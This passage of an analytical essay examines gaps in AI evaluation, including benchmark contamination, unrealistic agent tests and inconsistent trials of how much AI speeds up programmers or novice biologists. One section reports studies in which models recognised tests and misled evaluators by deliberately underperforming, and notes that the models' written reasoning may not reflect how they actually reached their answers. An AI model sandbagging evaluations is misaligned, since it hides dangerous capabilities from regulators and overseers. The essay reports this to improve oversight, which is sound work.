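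In the 2025 results reported in the First Key Update, agents were far from dependable at office work. In customer service simulations that experts judged realistic in 90% of cases, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. In a simulation of a small software firm, the best agents finished 30% of 175 tasks, which included gathering information and writing emails. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip or buying something, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. In the same period, the leading models were solving over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

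These numbers are out of date. METR's latest time horizons for software tasks are more than ten times longer than those of autumn 2025, and agents would presumably do much better on the same simulations today. But Hong still found a gap for the top models of late 2026.

The second full report calls this the evaluation gap, meaning that existing tests do not reliably show how systems perform in real use. This is partly because benchmark designers need tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. In a real job, the instructions may be incomplete, several answers may be acceptable, and much of the necessary knowledge may be known only to colleagues. Automatic marking also misses some kinds of quality. Bengio cites one study in which AI-generated code ran at least three times slower than human solutions, which a test of correct output would not catch. Because most evaluations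 are in English, they may also overstate what a system can do for people who use other languages.

A newer part of the problem is that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it. According to the First Key Update, a small number of studies had shown models identifying an evaluation and producing outputs that misled the evaluators, for example by underperforming. Most of this evidence came from laboratory experiments under particular conditions, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere. Examples of models simply recognising a test are easier to find. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on one of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI examined, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

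That remark is harmless, since a programmer in an exam might think the same, and it does not show that the model would have written different code for a customer. The worry is greater in safety testing. Unlike contamination, deliberate underperformance makes a model look less capable than it is, so a regulator could approve a system with a dangerous skill that the tests missed. Researchers can look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning, but studies cited in the Key Update found that this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

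### Larger, newer or secret tests

The January 2025 report recommended large, diverse datasets that grow over time. New tasks are the simplest defence against contamination, because a model cannot have memorised something that did not exist when it was trained, but collecting enough of them is difficult. Chen and colleagues used only 110 newer tasks, so GPT-5.4-mini's score of 17.3% on them has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. New tasks may also differ in difficulty from older ones. The same model scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified, almost 30 points more. The disguise experiment suggests that familiar code accounts for about 11 of those points, and much of the remaining difference may be because the newer tasks were harder.

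Disguising old tasks avoids this difficulty because the underlying problems stay the same. Templates like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues can produce thousands of new questions with little effort. Both methods work only where a program can confirm that the altered task still has a known correct answer, which excludes most office work.

OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, and cites GDPval as an example. Professionals write its tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. This approach reduces the risk of contamination and allows for work that has no single correct answer, but it is expensive. Outsiders also have to trust the organisation that runs the test, which in this case sells some of the models being tested.

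Finding the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro required access to the task descriptions, the hidden tests, the reference solutions and the models' failed attempts. If all 731 tasks had been secret, a model could have received a misleading score for years without anyone outside noticing. The best arrangement is probably to keep the tasks secret but let independent auditors inspect them. Audits are also becoming cheaper because AI agents can do much of the work, though they miss some broken tasks. In OpenAI's review, agents identified 200 and human engineers identified 249. However, secrecy does not stop a model from recognising a test by how artificial it looks. To prevent that, evaluators need tasks that closely resemble real use, which are the most expensive kind to make.

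## The third gap: no common standard for measuring how much AI helps people

The simplest way to calculate uplift is to compare two similar groups of people:

uplift = average outcome with AI − average outcome with existing tools

Some researchers report a ratio instead, which can make the same result look very different. If AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 1% to 3%, the difference is two percentage points but the ratio is three. Both measures require data on people working with and without AI, which ordinary benchmarks do not provide.

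### Why a model's score does not give the uplift

The second full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites one study to show that a model's accuracy when tested alone does not reliably predict how well people do with it. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave 650 online workers multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers also had each model answer every question 50 times without a person.

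On its own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average. The gap between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama was 9 points, or 5 points when they had to try each question themselves first. Users often described a question less clearly than the benchmark does, which lowered GPT-4o's performance. They also caught some of the AI's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

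The model's accuracy on a question also only weakly predicted how much the model improved people's answers to it. The correlation was about 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, although measurement noise accounts for some of the shortfall.

This supports the January 2025 report's first challenge for policymakers, that standardised tests may miss what AI can do when helping a person. A rule based on benchmark scores would have treated these two models as very different, even though the difference for their users was fairly small. But ChatBench does not quite measure uplift in the January report's sense, because it compares people using AI with people who had no outside help, not even a search engine.

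### How a trial measures uplift

The January report's figure of 56% for GitHub Copilot comes from a simple randomised trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 professional programmers through a freelancing site in 2022 and split them at random into two groups. One group got Copilot and a one-minute introductory video. Everyone then had to write a basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests, and the group with Copilot took 56% less time.

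Because chance decided who got Copilot, the groups should have differed in skill and motivation only by luck. If the gap in their times is too large for luck to explain, Copilot must have caused it. This holds for those programmers, that task and that version of Copilot. Anybody who runs such a trial has to make at least five choices, and no standard says how:

1. They choose the participants. Beginners often gain more from AI than experts do, so a trial of beginners will tend to give a larger figure.
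2. They decide what the comparison group may use. A ban on all AI is increasingly artificial, since ordinary search engines now contain AI as well.
3. They set the tasks. A short, self-contained task is easy to time but leaves out most of a programmer's job, and a model may have seen many similar programs in training.
4. They fix the model version, along with the training and tools that go with it. The result starts to age when the next model comes out.
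5. They pick an outcome, such as time, the share of people who succeed, the quality of the work or the amount of it.

### Software: from 56% faster to 19% slower

For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, typical of work at a large company. Those with AI took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error. Bengio and colleagues present two further results together in the First Key Update. Developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks in large experiments at major companies. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a smaller trial, found that AI made 16 experienced developers slower.

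Studies even use different units, so the same improvement can appear as different percentages. Someone who finishes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79).

| Trial | Participants | Work | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | One small program | 56% less |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One complex company task | About 21% less |
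| Company experiments in the First Key Update | Developers at major companies | Workplace tasks | About 21% less (converted) |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced open-source developers | 246 tasks in their own projects | 19% more |

Becker and colleagues at METR randomised tasks rather than people. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. Each developer listed real problems that needed fixing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was prohibited, they could still use search engines. The developers recorded their screens and reported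 their own working times, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The measure was:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The raw averages show a 34% slowdown. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Correcting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

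The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. I think the developers' error is the trial's most important result for anyone who measures uplift by asking people, because even after many hours of experience they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

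The slowdown is easier to explain. The developers knew their large projects very well, so they had less to gain from an assistant that did not, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects, and that better models might reverse the result even in the same setting.

### The missing comparison group

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) ran a similar trial to find out whether better models had changed the result of the first study. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

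METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any problem that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

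Randomisation protects against bias only among the people and tasks that enter a trial. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to join the group without it, and a design that worked in early 2025 had partly stopped working within a year. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them. Assigning tasks would bring back the artificial tasks that METR had wanted to avoid.

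### Counting code or counting products

Studies of ordinary work avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but researchers then need another way to estimate what would have happened without it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The official measure of output was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

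Some of that increase may not be due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. That estimate is causal only if the adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They consider it well supported that AI increased output, but uncertain by how much.

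The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target of this kind encourages it. However, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would not reveal problems that take years to appear.

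*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the study's estimates for developers who had adopted code completion and both main kinds of coding agent. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

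| Outcome | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So the same tools raised output by 30% or multiplied it by 17, depending on what the researchers counted. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. If writing code takes half the time needed for a release and AI makes it ten times faster, the release still takes 55% of the original time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the release would still take half the original time.

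Their design also assumes that nothing else changed the developers' output from one year to the next. They checked this by applying the same method to tools without AI. Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit to users. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces.

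### A null result in biology

Although the details of uplift tests for weapons risks are often confidential, one large trial is now public. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks chosen for their relevance to misuse. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

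Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore evidence against a fivefold or tenfold increase, but it is compatible with AI doubling or halving the success rate. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI tripled the success rate to about 20%.

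Some results suggest a smaller benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

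The trial also provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who might ask better questions and notice more errors. It doesn't cover current models either, because it ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. Policymakers therefore can't treat it as evidence that the models of December 2026 are safe. Researchers could repeat the trial with each new generation of models, but it takes eight weeks in a laboratory, plus months of preparation and analysis, so the results will usually cover models that developers have since replaced.

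### What usage data can and cannot tell

AI companies have records of millions of real conversations. A chart in the First Key Update, based on an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, compares each occupation's share of the US workforce with how often its tasks come up in those conversations. Use was highest for professions such as software development and lowest for those involving physical labour.

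These data are useful for seeing where people try AI, but they don't measure how much it helps them. A conversation about a contract counts the same whether it saves a lawyer a day or wastes an hour. The data also cover only one company's users, who may differ from other companies' users.

Researchers can get closer to measuring uplift by estimating how long the work in a transcript would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this for seven METR technical staff and estimated that AI made the tasks they used it for about 1.5 to 13 times faster. The paper describes this as a soft upper bound on uplift. A chart that AI makes in five minutes instead of an hour counts as a twelvefold time saving, even if nobody would have thought it worth an hour's work. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value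 separately in a survey on AI use around March 2026, though it warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that the use of AI inside AI companies is still the least visible. This matters because AI that speeds up AI research could also bring new risks sooner.

Outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which seems doubtful to me because lines of code rose far more than any other measure in Demirer and colleagues' study.

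Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to Codex, an OpenAI coding tool whose code is public. It asked language models to judge how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained work that the models judged would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this too as an upper bound on the time saved.

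Researchers can improve on such guesses when they have better access to data. The company that He and colleagues studied gave them its private code history and AI usage logs but took no part in the analysis. Demirer and colleagues combined public records with internal data from Microsoft. With similar access to an AI company's records, outsiders could check what the extra code is worth.

### Standards for evaluation

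*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes several new governance frameworks that call for model evaluations and more transparency. They include the European Union's General-purpose AI Code of Practice, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a reporting framework from the G7 and the OECD. At least 12 AI companies also have their own safety frameworks.

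Rules can require evaluations even when there is no agreed method for carrying them out. The Update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in the G7 scheme, few of which disclosed their full methods. It also cites research showing that evaluation reports omit details readers need to interpret them. Many company frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its real-world effects. Uplift trials could supply part of that connection, but the Update describes no common procedure for them. It reports a shortage of shared metrics only for safeguards, such as how well a model resists misuse.

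The January 2025 full report described the third gap as a lack of common standards. The February 2026 full report instead described the evidence on how AI augments human capabilities as "inconclusive", because success depends on the task and the user's skill. Most of the studies it cited found a benefit, and the main exception was the study that found a 19% slowdown.

The newer wording correctly describes the effect as varying, and no standard could reduce it to a single number. But readers may take this wording to mean that more studies will eventually settle the matter. Much of the disagreement arises because studies used different people, tools and outcomes, and more studies of the same kind would add to it. A modest standard could let researchers design their own trials but require them to state all five choices, report a confidence interval and include at least one outcome used in earlier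 work. Readers could then tell whether two results differ because AI helped one group more or because the researchers measured different things.
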